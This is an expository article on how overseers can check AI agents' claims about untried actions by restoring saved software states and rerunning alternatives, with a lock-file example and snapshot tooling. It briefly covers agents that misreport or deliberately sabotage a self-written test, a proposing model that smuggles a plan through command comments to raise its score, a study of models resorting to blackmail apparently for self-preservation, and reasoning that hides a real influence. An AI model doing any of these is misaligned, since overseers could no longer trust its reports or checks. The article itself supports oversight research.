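# Testing claims about untried actions by rerunning software environments from a saved state

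## What rerunning from a saved state can settle

A counterfactual claim is a statement about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. An agent here is a language model together with the program that lets it call tools, read the results and choose its next step, for instance to fix a bug or process a refund. Agents often make counterfactual claims when they explain their work, such as that another approach would have failed or that a certain change prevented a crash. The overseer, meaning the person or model that must judge what the agent did or said, usually can't check these claims because the other action never took place. But when a task runs entirely in software, the overseer can restore the software to its state before the agent acted, take the other action and see what happens.

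### One unit, one history

Statisticians have a standard account of why counterfactual claims resist checking. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considers a unit $u$ (a pupil, a plot of land, a machine), two treatments $t$ and $c$, and a response $Y$ that someone measures afterwards. $Y_t(u)$ is the response the unit would show under $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ the response it would show under $c$. The causal effect of $t$ on this unit, relative to $c$, is the difference

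$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

Holland's "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that nobody can observe both terms of the formula for the same unit. A fourth grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one, so one of the two test scores never exists. The formula also shows that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so "it helped" is incomplete without a comparison.

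Holland describes two ways around the problem. The statistical approach estimates an average effect over many units, ideally after assigning treatments at random. That average is of little help to an overseer who wants to know about one particular run, and Holland warns that it may be irrelevant to the one unit of interest. The scientific approach keeps the single unit but relies on assumptions. Someone who flicks a light switch and concludes that the switch turned on the light assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. An experimenter who tries both treatments in turn on one unit must assume that the response does not depend on when the trial takes place (temporal stability) and that the first trial does not affect the second (causal transience). An experimenter who tries them on two different units must assume that the two respond alike (unit homogeneity). Careful laboratory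 work can make these assumptions plausible, but it cannot prove them.

These conditions are much easier to satisfy in software. Brady Neal, in the blog post *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference*, observes that a program can be run again with a different value for the treatment. One of Neal's examples is a learning agent in a state with three possible actions. Running the program from that state once for each action, with everything else fixed, including the random seed, produces all three outcomes for comparison. In the ordinary world, waiting and then trying the second action doesn't give the same comparison, because the unit has by then received the first treatment, a pause and the second treatment.

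Researchers already use simulations, which can be rerun, to study how well people and language models forecast the effects of untried actions. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called FOCUS on questions of the form "how would history have been different if this actor had done something else?". Since nobody can rerun history, the programme had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations instead. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does something similar for language models with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. The researchers copy a saved game, make one change to the copy (switching a civilisation's form of government, or adding 500 gold to its treasury) and play on, then score forecasts against what happens in the changed game.

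Freeciv is a simplified world, as Lee and colleagues say, and its results may not hold outside it. But when an agent repairs code in a sandbox, the sandbox is where it did the work, so a rerun there tests the situation the claim is about rather than a model of it.

### The lock-file case

In a constructed example, a coding agent is trying to get a project's tests to pass in a container, a sealed-off system with its own files and running programs. The tests depend on a service in the same container, and they fail. At step 12 the agent finds a lock file, a small file that a program creates to show it is using a resource and that can remain after a crash. The agent deletes it, but the run still fails. The agent then writes in its report that restarting the service instead of deleting the file "would not have helped".

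The agent's messages and tool outputs may not show whether a restart would have helped. The service may still have had the old lock in memory, in which case deleting the file changed nothing and a restart would have cleared the lock. Or the project's code may have a bug that a restart couldn't fix.

The container is the *environment*, the software world in which the agent acts. Its *state* at a given moment is everything in it that can affect what happens next, not only the files on disk. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, separate the environment's state from the state of its running processes, such as open files and the position of a random-number generator, and separate both from the history that the agent sees. In the lock-file case, the file is part of the environment's state, whatever the service holds in memory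 is part of the process state, and the record of steps 1 to 11 in the agent's context is the history. A check has to reproduce all three correctly. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the environment's state from which the environment can start again. To *restore* is to return the environment and the agent's own context to an earlier state.

A *checker* is a program that decides from the final state whether the task succeeded, ignoring what the agent says about its success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For coding agents, the natural checker is a test suite. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use tests withheld from the agent in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, a method for training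 coding agents.

### The check in five moves

Under ideal conditions the overseer would test the agent's claim as follows.

1. Restore the state before step 12. The lock file is back, and the service is in whatever condition it was in at that moment. The agent's context ends at step 11, so it contains no record of the deletion or of the failure that came later.
2. Restart the service. This is the *replacement action*, and its output goes into the agent's context as the result of step 12.
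3. Let the same agent continue, with the same model, settings and tools, until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Everything after the replacement action, including the agent's later choices, is the *continuation*.
4. Run the checker on the final state.
5. Restore the same state again, delete the lock file as the agent originally did, let the agent continue and compare the two results.

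The last move is needed even though the original run is known to have failed, because a run restarted from the same point can end differently. This *placebo rerun* shows how much restarting alone changes the outcome. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds a benchmark on the same sequence. It takes failed runs in a simulated back office, asks a model to name one step and one replacement action, and lets the original agent continue from there. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the agent's own action at the same step.

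For the lock-file case, write $Y(a)$ for the checker's verdict after action $a$ at step 12, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The quantity of interest is

$$Y(\text{restart}) - Y(\text{delete}),$$

which is Holland's causal effect, with the container and agent just before step 12 as the unit. If the restart leads to success and the deletion to failure, the agent's claim was false. If both fail, the claim holds up. If both succeed, the original failure owed something to chance, and the comparison gives no reason to credit the restart with an improvement.

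The agent makes its own choices after the replacement, so the result depends on those choices as well as on the restart. The agent might restart the service, see the tests fail again and delete the lock file at step 13 anyway, or it might use the working service to find a second fault. "Would not have helped" is naturally read as a claim about how this agent's run would have ended, and on that reading the test should include the agent's later behaviour. Other claims, such as those about a command's immediate effect, need a different stopping point.

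### Conditions

The check depends on how accurately the state is restored, and Li and colleagues give an exact criterion for this. Let $\sigma$ be the operation that takes a snapshot of a state $s$ and $\rho$ the operation that restores it. A sandbox is *forkable at horizon* $h$ if any fixed sequence of $h$ actions, executed from $\rho(\sigma(s))$, gives the same distribution of trajectories as it would from $s$. If nothing is random, the resulting states must be identical. The criterion concerns behaviour, so matching bytes in two snapshots do not guarantee that a sandbox meets it.

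Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how this can go wrong. They took 24 saved states of a benchmark environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, restored each one five times and ran a fixed script from it, without a language model. All runs used the same random seed, and the five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot did not record how far the original run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. When they saved and restored that position too, the differences disappeared. In Holland's terms, the copies were homogeneous among themselves, but the original was a different unit. An overseer can detect this by comparing the copies with the original run, but not by comparing them only with one another. The final grade never changed,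 so checking only for success would not have revealed the differences either. Nobody has measured how a language model would react to such differences.

The environment must be isolated from the outside world during the check. Suppose the service in the lock-file case kept its data on an outside server. Any changes the agent made there after step 12 would survive the restore, so the restarted service would read data that did not exist at step 12. Outside changes can also affect the rerun, as when the agent installs a package and receives a newer version than the first time. Canale and Soulis avoid these problems by simulating everything, including the e-mail outbox. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which presents a tool for tracing an agent's failure to a step, excludes real tools with side effects from its scope.

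$Y(\text{restart})$ may be 1 in one continuation and 0 in the next, because language models usually pick their words at random from a distribution. Shah points out that models hosted by a provider vary even at the setting meant to remove this randomness, since the arithmetic depends on how the provider batches requests. Li and colleagues say that a single pair of continuations in their examples does not establish what an action contributed. The overseer can fix the random draws where the system allows it. Otherwise, the overseer has to replace the single verdicts in the formula with success rates over several continuations, and the answer becomes a difference in probability.

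Finally, a program must be able to check the outcome. It can check "the tests would have passed" or "the customer would have received the right refund", which Canale and Soulis check to the cent, but not "users would have found the other design clearer", however well the environment restores. Even when a program can check the outcome, it tests only what its author thought to write down, so a rerun that shows an action "would have helped" shows only that it would have satisfied the checker. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution was better for the user. A rerun scored with that test would have counted the better solution as a failure.

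### What the check replaces

Without a rerun, the overseer judges from the transcript how plausible the claim sounds. An agent that knows more about the system than its overseer can unintentionally make a false claim sound plausible, and a true claim can sound like an excuse. With a rerun, the overseer can check whether the restart would have changed the result, regardless of how the claim was worded. The rerun does not show whether the agent had good grounds for the claim, since an agent can guess correctly.

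Reading a transcript seems to be a poor substitute for rerunning. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark in which models read a failed run and name the decisive step, with a best accuracy of about 14%. That figure is weak evidence today, because current models are stronger and the benchmark's labels are open to dispute. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a transcript alone shows which events occurred together with a failure but not which of them caused it, a limit that applies however capable the reader is.

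A case from *ReplayRCA* shows the difference with models from 2026. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued several refunds and sent an e-mail, but the checker rejected the run because the e-mail lacked required content. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the full transcript, told them that the run had failed but not why, and asked each for a single replacement action. Nine models rewrote the e-mail. With each rewrite, the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five when it repeated its own e-mail. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead replaced the action before the e-mail, raising the last refund from 2.66 to 12.26 euros. The checker had found no fault with the refunds, although suspecting them was reasonable because this kind of task has many traps about amounts and deductions. The agent failed all five continuations with the larger refund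 but succeeded in three of five with the original, so the change lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's replacements were still helpful on average, raising the success rate by 47 points across all 62 failures in the benchmark.

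## Turning an agent's claim into a test

When the lock-file agent writes that a restart "would not have helped", it could mean that the service would have refused to restart, that the tests would still have failed right after a restart, or that its own run would have failed in the end. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and each needs a different rerun to test it. The overseer has to decide which one to test before restoring a saved state.

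### Claims and the reruns they need

Claims about the immediate result of one action, such as "restarting the service would have given a permission error", are the easiest to test. The overseer restores the saved state, runs the command and reads the output. The agent does not have to run, so its randomness does not affect the result.

A claim can also concern a fixed sequence of actions, such as "if I had restarted the service and then run the tests, they would have passed". A script can carry out the sequence. Li and colleagues' criterion for a forkable sandbox applies directly, with the length of the script as the horizon $h$.

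If the claim is about how the run would have ended, the agent has to make its later decisions again, because an edited transcript cannot show whether it would have noticed a fault and recovered. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching for evidence in several rounds, replaces the evidence or the query in one round and then lets the agent resume live from the next. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, re-executes its repairs on programming and arithmetic tasks, but on web-browsing tasks it asks a language model to judge the modified transcript. That judgment is a prediction, so an overseer should not record it as a test.

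"A restart would probably have worked" is a claim about a success rate, so it takes many continuations to test.

Some claims are too vague to run. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, describe a system that answers "what if" questions about controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It separates questions about a different action from questions about a different style of behaviour and questions about a different control strategy. Their test case is a set of four water tanks, where the controller sets the voltage of two pumps. To simulate a more "conservative" controller, the system computes new voltages from the old ones by

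$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t^{\text{prev}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}), \qquad 0<\alpha<1,$$

so that each voltage moves only part of the way towards the value the controller originally chose. An "aggressive" controller gets $\alpha>1$. Shell commands have no such dial. If a coding agent says that "a more careful approach" would have taken too long, the overseer has to choose a particular careful approach, and the result holds only for that one.

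### "Nothing else would have worked"

Agents sometimes claim that their action was the only one that could have succeeded. If $a^*$ is the action taken and $A$ the set of available actions, the claim is

$$Y(a)=0 \quad\text{for every } a\in A \text{ other than } a^*.$$

One successful alternative refutes an agent's claim that no other action would have worked. Failed alternatives don't prove the claim unless the set of possible actions is small and closed, so that the overseer can try them all. This is possible in a game with three legal moves and no randomness, but a shell accepts an unlimited number of commands. A narrower claim, such as "neither restarting the service nor killing the process would have freed the lock", is easier to settle because the overseer can test every action it lists.

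There is some reason to doubt necessity claims. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that several different edits could each repair the same failed task, using *DoVer*, a system that turns a guess about a failure into an edit and a rerun. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, a failure that can be corrected at either step. On the other hand, 5 of the 62 failures in their benchmark were not fixed by any of the 13 models. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which one action cannot fix. This is plausible, but thirteen proposals per failure don't establish it.

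The overseer also has to check that the successful rerun did not use the action in question. If the agent restarts the service at step 12, deletes the lock file at step 13 and then passes the tests, deleting the file may still have been necessary. Where results vary between runs, one success refutes the claim that an alternative could not have worked, but not the claim that it was unlikely to work.

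### Claims about motives

An agent may also explain why it acted, for example by saying "I deleted the file because I wanted to avoid downtime." The overseer can restore the container and restart the service instead of deleting the file to test whether there would have been downtime. This doesn't test whether the wish to avoid downtime led to the deletion, because the overseer forces the restart rather than letting the agent choose.

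A test of motives has to rerun the choice instead. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with the reasoning that models write before they answer, using a scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and, at each sentence, had the model rewrite the rest 100 times. Sentences about self-preservation made almost no difference. When such content was absent from the whole text, the distribution of outcomes shifted by only about 0.001 to 0.003 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence.

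This is evidence about what the written sentences do, but a model could still have a motive that it never writes down. Another of their experiments shows that written reasoning can leave out a real influence. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected 40 reasoning texts that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted parts of these texts under the same questions without the hint. The more of a text they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible for the change.

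### What to fix before the rerun

For claims about outcomes, the overseer should write down, before seeing any result, the step, the replacement action, who continues the run after it, the step budget and the outcome measure. Otherwise the overseer can keep adjusting the test until it gives the expected answer, and the agent can say afterwards that it meant something else.

Testing a claim requires identifying the step it refers to. "Instead of deleting the file" refers to the step where the agent deleted the file, but "another approach would have failed" may not refer to any particular step. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failed runs for which human annotators had named one decisive step, and considered the label uncertain in 14. In 9 of those 14, the agent had made several separate attempts at the task, each of which could contain its own mistake. A claim about such a run needs a separate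 test for each attempt it might refer to.

Restarting the whole task can't replace rerunning from a chosen step, because a restart also changes the steps before it. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems doing web tasks. Complete reruns reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. The paper's own tool, which replays the recorded model and tool outputs up to a chosen point, reproduced it 81% of the time. So if a complete rerun with a new instruction succeeds, the system may have avoided the original problem by luck.

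The overseer should write the exact command for the replacement action. "Restart the service" could mean shutting it down cleanly or killing its process before starting it again, and only one of these may clear the lock. If the agent writes the command to test its own claim, it could get the service's name wrong, accidentally or deliberately, and make the restart fail.

Executing a command is also more reliable than telling an agent to execute it. Ma and colleagues change instructions and plans, which the agent may not follow. In one case, they told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a paper. The agent had no tool for jumping there, so it scrolled down one page. The run failed, but this did not show that looking at the bottom was a bad idea. They therefore count a hypothesis as refuted only if the agent carried out the change in at least two of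 three reruns and still made little progress. On the two harder sets of tasks, 58% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive. After they gave the agent a scrolling tool and better handling of PDF files, the same method solved this case and two others.

The reasoning that the agent wrote just before its original action should also be removed. Otherwise the agent's context will contain a decision to delete the file, followed by a restart. Macar and colleagues found that sentences foreign to a model's train of thought often had little effect on its decision, while sentences the model might have written at that point had larger and more consistent effects. They tested sentences in reasoning, not tool calls, so it is only a guess that agents treat an out-of-place action the same way.

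**The step budget.** If the original run had a limit of 30 steps, a continuation from step 12 should get only the remaining steps. The placebo rerun needs the same limit. The overseer should also run the checker when the steps run out. Canale and Soulis set aside 31 runs that had reached their step limit, and the agent had completed the task in 26 of them.

**The outcome measure.** A claim that the service "would have crashed" needs a check for crashes, since the tests could fail for other reasons. A pass-or-fail checker is too coarse for claims such as "I would have got further". Ma and colleagues take up to five milestones from a human solution and count how many more of them the rerun reaches, as a share of the total. But a language model decides whether the agent has reached each milestone, so its errors affect the result. For this reason, Shah prefers outcomes that a fixed rule can decide.

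### Who continues

The verdict can also depend on who makes the decisions after the replacement action. Reinforcement learning has a standard notation for this. Kim and colleagues use it in the form $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. If success counts as 1 and everything else as 0, with no discount for delay, this becomes

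$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=P(\text{success}\mid \text{state } s,\ \text{action } a,\ \text{then } \pi).$$

So an action has no success rate of its own until the overseer has specified $\pi$.

Suppose that in the lock-file case the service still has the old lock in memory and a restart clears it. But the service then refuses connections for thirty seconds while it loads its data.

- A script restarts the service and runs the tests at once. They fail.
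- The original agent restarts the service, sees "connection refused" and concludes that the restart has broken something. It spends its remaining steps reinstalling packages, and the run fails.
- A stronger agent restarts the service, reads its log, waits and runs the tests again. They pass.

The claim "A restart would not have helped" is true if the original agent continues the run but false if the stronger agent takes over. Adding a pause to the script would also reverse its result. Which result to use depends on what the overseer wants to know. The same agent should continue when the overseer is judging its statement about its own run. A script is better for testing statements about the software, and a stronger agent can show whether the task was still solvable from the saved state.

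Each choice needs its own placebo rerun. After deleting the file, the stronger agent might notice the lock in memory and restart the service itself. It would then succeed after either action, so the choice at step 12 would not affect whether it succeeded. If the overseer compared the stronger agent's success after the restart with the original agent's failure after the deletion, it would wrongly attribute the effect of the stronger agent's skill to the restart.

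Capable agents often recover in this way. Canale and Soulis looked for repeatable failures by Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest agent whose runs they collected. They found three in 210 attempts. When they restored these runs and repeated the agent's own action, the agent went on to succeed in 60%, 80% and 80% of the continuations.

### Instructions hidden in the replacement action

The overseer might replace the deletion with this command:

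`restart service  # takes 30 s to load, wait before testing`

The shell ignores everything after the `#`, but the agent reads the whole line in its context. The agent waits, and the tests pass. The overseer might conclude that restarting would have helped, although the original agent would have failed without the comment.

A model that proposes a replacement action could raise its score by sending the agent a plan. To prevent this, Canale and Soulis delete the free-text fields that would hold an action's reason or summary, shorten other text, and make sure that tools never repeat free text in their output. The proposing model can then influence the agent only through what the action does and the information it returns.

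This restricts the channel but doesn't close it. An e-mail needs a subject and a body, so some text has to remain, and one model put a sum in euros in its subject line. Code is harder to restrict because commands and file edits are themselves text, and comments, file names and error messages can carry advice. An overseer can choose replacements from a fixed list of commands or remove the comments. As a control, the overseer can also attach the same text to a command that does nothing. If the agent then succeeds as often as it did with the restart, the help probably came from the text.

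Giving the agent instructions is legitimate when testing whether advice would have helped. At a suspicious step, Luan and colleagues insert a message that, for example, points out a violated constraint and asks for an action that respects it. This repaired 20% of the failed runs in one attempt, while the best method that restarted the whole task repaired 7% in up to three attempts. The result supports giving specific advice at the right step, but it does not show that any particular action would have rescued a run, because the agent chose its own action after being told what was wrong.

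### What tends to happen and what would have happened

Suppose the original agent continues ten times after the restart, without any comment, and succeeds in seven. This result estimates how often it succeeds after a restart from this state. It doesn't show what would have happened in the original run, where a scheduled job may have been about to take the lock again two seconds later.

Judea Pearl's theory of causation separates the two questions. It describes a system by equations in which each variable depends on its causes and on a noise term that stands for everything else. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, write an agent's run in this form:

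$$A_t=f_A(S_t,U_t^A),\qquad S_{t+1}=f_S(S_t,A_t,U_t^S).$$

The action $A_t$ depends on the state $S_t$, which here includes the agent's context, and on the randomness $U_t^A$ in the model's choice of words. The next state depends on $S_t$, $A_t$ and the randomness $U_t^S$ in the environment. Finding out what would have happened in one particular run takes three steps.

1. *Abduction*: infer from the recorded run what values the noise terms had.
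2. *Action*: replace the equation for the action at step 12 by "restart" and leave the others alone.
3. *Prediction*: run the equations forward with the inferred noise.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the last step as running the modified model with the inferred noise as its random seed. Without abduction, the procedure answers a question about an intervention in general, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out. Continuations with new random draws answer this general question. Pona and colleagues note that averaging the single-run answers over all cases should give back the general tendency. A 70% success rate could mean that success is certain in 70% of the possible runs and failure is certain in the rest, and the rate alone doesn't show which group the original run belonged to.

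A snapshot makes abduction much easier because the restored state already includes the effects of any randomness in steps 1 to 11. Only the randomness from step 12 onwards is unknown. If the agent and the environment are both deterministic from that point, one rerun answers both questions. Otherwise, the single-run question has an exact answer only if the system logged the later randomness and can reuse it. This includes the random numbers behind the model's choice of words, the environment's random seeds and the timing of outside events such as the scheduled job. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a method for producing altered versions of student essays, shows that the model's randomness can be replayed by storing the sampling noise and using it again with a changed prompt.

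If nobody logged the noise, the output narrows it down but does not determine it, because many noise values lead to the same word. Pona and colleagues therefore obtain a distribution of answers even for a single run. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, study a language model that configures a simulated mobile network, where they know the model's noise but have to infer the network's from its behaviour. They obtained the true answer by rerunning the network with the original seed and a changed request. Their estimate of data throughput had an average error of 0.15, against 0.28 for a new run that ignored what had happened the first time, even though the new run used the real test network and their estimate came from a simplified copy. Both networks were versions of one simulator, so the advantage may be smaller where the copy is less faithful.

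Logged noise is useful only with the sampling method that produced it. Suppose that after deleting the file, the agent runs the tests with probability 0.5, reads the log with 0.3 and gives up with 0.2, and that in the original run it read the log. After a restart instead of the deletion, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.54 and 0.36. One sampling method lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a point. A draw of 0.7 falls on "read the log" in the first case and on "give up" in the second. Another method adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the option with the largest sum, using noise from the Gumbel distribution so that each option is chosen with the correct probability. With the same noise, the agent would certainly read the log again under this method, because neither alternative has become more likely relative to it. *Counterfactual Token Generation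 in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this property counterfactual stability. The two methods produce the same success rates but can give different outcomes for a single run.

Replaying the noise can also preserve the number of the option an agent chose without preserving the meaning of the choice. In an example from Pona and colleagues, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the noise from the first scene makes the agent more likely to pick 2 again, even though its first choice was cautious. Pona and colleagues propose inferring the counterfactual from the action's meaning instead, which requires someone to decide which aspects of the meaning matter.

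Pearl's second step also forces the restart from outside. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) contrasts this with a reading in which the rules stay the same and the background conditions differ. On that reading, the agent might have chosen to restart the service because it had read the log, and then it would also have known to wait. Forcing the command doesn't give the agent that knowledge. To test the backtracking reading, an overseer has to change what the agent saw before step 12 instead of forcing the command.

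When a provider hosts the model, the overseer usually can't access the random numbers used to sample its outputs. The overseer can then test the claim that an action "would have worked" only as a claim about what tends to happen.

### Backup causes

Now suppose deleting the lock file did work and the agent says, "my deletion made the tests pass". The overseer restores step 12, replaces the deletion with a harmless command and lets the agent continue. This time the agent deletes the file at step 13, and the tests pass again. The deletion at step 12 was not necessary, but it would be odd to say it had nothing to do with the original success.

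Philosophers use the term preemption for cases in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Such cases are a well-known problem for theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have occurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led David Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of the best-known theory of this kind. Hitchcock (2007) found none of the many attempts to deal with preemption and related cases entirely satisfactory. An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute, but should record separately whether the action was needed and whether it produced the result.

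The backup may be in the environment, such as a scheduled job that removes old lock files every minute, or in the agent, which still has the same plan. Macar and colleagues found the second kind in written reasoning, where a model often restates an idea after they remove it. They count how many times they have to remove an idea before it stays away, and measure its effect using only texts in which it never returns. All types of sentence looked about equally important under a simpler measure that included texts in which the idea came back. Once they excluded those texts, planning sentences looked more important than the others.

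The same approach works for actions. If a rerun doesn't change the outcome, the overseer looks through the continuation for another action that had the same effect. A second rerun can block that action, for instance by making the file impossible to delete and switching off the scheduled job. If the tests now fail, removing the lock file mattered, whichever action did it. A run can also contain two mistakes, either of which would make it fail. Correcting only one doesn't change the outcome, so the overseer has to correct both before dividing the blame between them.

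The table lists the claims with the rerun that each requires. A positive result is one that matches the claim.

| Claim | Required rerun | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This command would have given an error" | Restore, execute the command, read the output | The claim is true for this state | The claim is false for this state |
| "These commands would have worked" | Restore, run them as a script | The claim is true for exactly this sequence | The sequence fails, though an agent that adapts might succeed |
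| "I would still have failed" | Same agent continues after the replacement; placebo rerun | Supports the claim, but one failure may be bad luck | The agent could have succeeded; the placebo shows whether the replacement made the difference |
| "It would probably have worked" | Many continuations with new random draws | Supports a claim about the tendency, not about the original run | The action seldom works from this state with this agent |
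| "It would have worked in that very run" | One continuation with the logged randomness | The claim is true of that run | The claim is false of that run |
| "Nothing else would have worked" | Try different alternatives | All fail: the claim survives without proof | One succeeds without the original action: the claim is false |
| "My action made the difference" | Leave the action out, then also block backups | The outcome changes: the action was needed | The outcome stays the same: the action was not needed but may still have produced the result |
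| "I did it for this reason" | None in the environment; regenerate the agent's reasoning and choice | The stated reason influences the choice | The stated reason has little influence; an unstated one remains possible |

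## Saving and restoring the state

Most tools for saving an environment save only part of the state that the lock-file check has to restore, so the overseer needs to know what a snapshot leaves out before trusting a result that depends on the missing state.

### Plain data and games

An environment is easiest to save when its whole state is data inside a single program, as in the simulated back office that Canale and Soulis use. A copy of the data is then a complete snapshot, as long as it includes the state of any random-number generator the program uses. Canale and Soulis don't need copies because their environment is deterministic. They start from the initial state and execute the agent's recorded actions again, up to the step they want to change. This should take little computation, since each action only changes some records.

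Game emulators are almost as convenient. An emulator imitates a games console in software, so it can save the console's memory and processor state to a file and load them later. The Arcade Learning Environment, a package in which agents play Atari 2600 games, lets the user choose whether a saved state includes the random-number generator. The choice matters when the package uses "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's new action and repeats the last one. If the saved state includes the generator, a rerun repeats actions at the same moments as the original, which suits a claim about that particular run. Otherwise, the repeats can happen at different moments in each rerun. In both cases, the saved state excludes the agent, so the overseer has to restore the agent separately.

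Go-Explore, an algorithm that Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, keeps an archive of promising states, returns to one of them and explores from there. Graviet and Shah (2026) applied the idea to coding agents in *Returning to Development States*, using snapshots of whole sandboxes instead of game positions.

### Re-executing the log

Saving a container's state takes the least storage if the overseer keeps only the starting image and a log of the agent's actions. To return to step 12, the overseer starts a fresh container and reruns the commands from steps 1 to 11. The model doesn't have to generate them again. Files, database rows and running services are restored if the commands produce them again.

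Re-executing the same commands doesn't always restore the same state. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* that the result can depend on how the operating system schedules processes, messages between processes, the current time and external systems. Re-execution also repeats any effects the commands have on the outside world.

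Restoring a state this way takes longer when the log is longer or contains slower actions. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured restores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, with agents that use tree search, which means they repeatedly return to earlier points to try other actions. A restore that copied the files back and re-executed the earlier actions took 14.2 seconds. Copying took 4% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and re-executing the actions took 51%. An earlier draft of the paper reported 0.15 to 0.52 seconds for a setup that re-executed only recorded file edits. The 14.2-second figure therefore doesn't apply to every task, and a log that contains a long compilation would take far longer to re-execute.

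### Copies of files

A file copy saves the result of the earlier steps instead of the steps. The version-control program Git saves only the files a project tracks. A container commit, which turns a container's current files into a new image, also keeps installed packages and configuration. But according to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, the commit loses the shell's context, running services, background jobs and open network connections.

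Graviet and Shah show that agents can fail when the copy leaves out part of the state. They built a repair task in which the agent's progress was in a database outside the project's Git repository, saved a partly finished state and gave new agents 200,000 tokens each to complete the task. Agents that started from a full snapshot succeeded in four of five attempts. Agents that received only the Git changes failed all five, as did agents that started from the beginning. On another task, where the progress was in the repository, restoring only the Git changes or replaying the commands led to success in all four attempts.

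Graviet, who works for Daytona, tested the company's own snapshots and designed the first task to need the database. The result is still believable because the checker required that database to exist. But the database was a file on disk, so an ordinary copy of the whole disk would also have preserved it. The experiment therefore shows that Git can miss important files, but not that an overseer has to save the memory of running programs.

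*TenonAgent* (2026), a system that removes sandboxes from memory and rebuilds them later, relies on files alone only under explicit conditions. The agent's conversation and progress must be kept outside the sandbox. Each action must run as a new process, and that process and everything it started must have ended before the save. No later action may need a background service, an open connection, a live shell or an interpreter's memory, and all lasting changes must be in designated directories. If a task doesn't meet these conditions, the system leaves the sandbox running. The lock-file case doesn't meet them because the service stays alive between the agent's actions.

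### Processes and terminals

CRIU, a Linux tool, can write a running process to disk and recreate it later, including its memory and list of open files. It doesn't save the contents of those files, so the overseer also has to copy them at the same moment. Zainullina and colleagues add that CRIU may fail to preserve memory that processes share or the channels between them. Restored processes can also get new identification numbers and lose the link to the process that started them.

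The other option is to restart the programs, which can be slow. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) addresses long sessions with interactive tools such as debuggers and chip-design software, where relaunching a tool to try each alternative takes so much time and memory that agents try fewer of them.

Terminal sessions are also hard to save. An agent may change to a directory, set a variable or activate a software environment, and later commands depend on these changes. DAPLab found that saving the shell process wasn't enough, because an interactive shell also depends on the terminal device attached to it. Many sandboxes avoid the problem by opening a new terminal for each command, but then the agent loses these changes between steps.

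### Virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A snapshot of its memory contains all its processes and the operating system's records of them, so services and terminals are restored together. The disk may need a separate snapshot. Firecracker, a program that runs small virtual machines, saves the memory but not the disk, while sandbox products such as E2B and CubeSandbox save both.

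DAPLab considers virtual machines too heavy for agents that branch often, because each snapshot includes an operating system and simulated devices that the task may not need. Dong and colleagues' measurements also showed this. E2B has to pause the machine to save it, and it spent 61% of its restore time waiting for the agent's first response after the machine resumed. These delays matter to an agent that backtracks hundreds of times, but an overseer who restores a state twenty times to check one claim can accept them in return for a more complete snapshot.

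### Saving only the changes

The state of a run changes little from one step to the next. In the searches that Dong and colleagues analysed, a step changed on average 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the files. Their system, DeltaBox, therefore saves only the changes.

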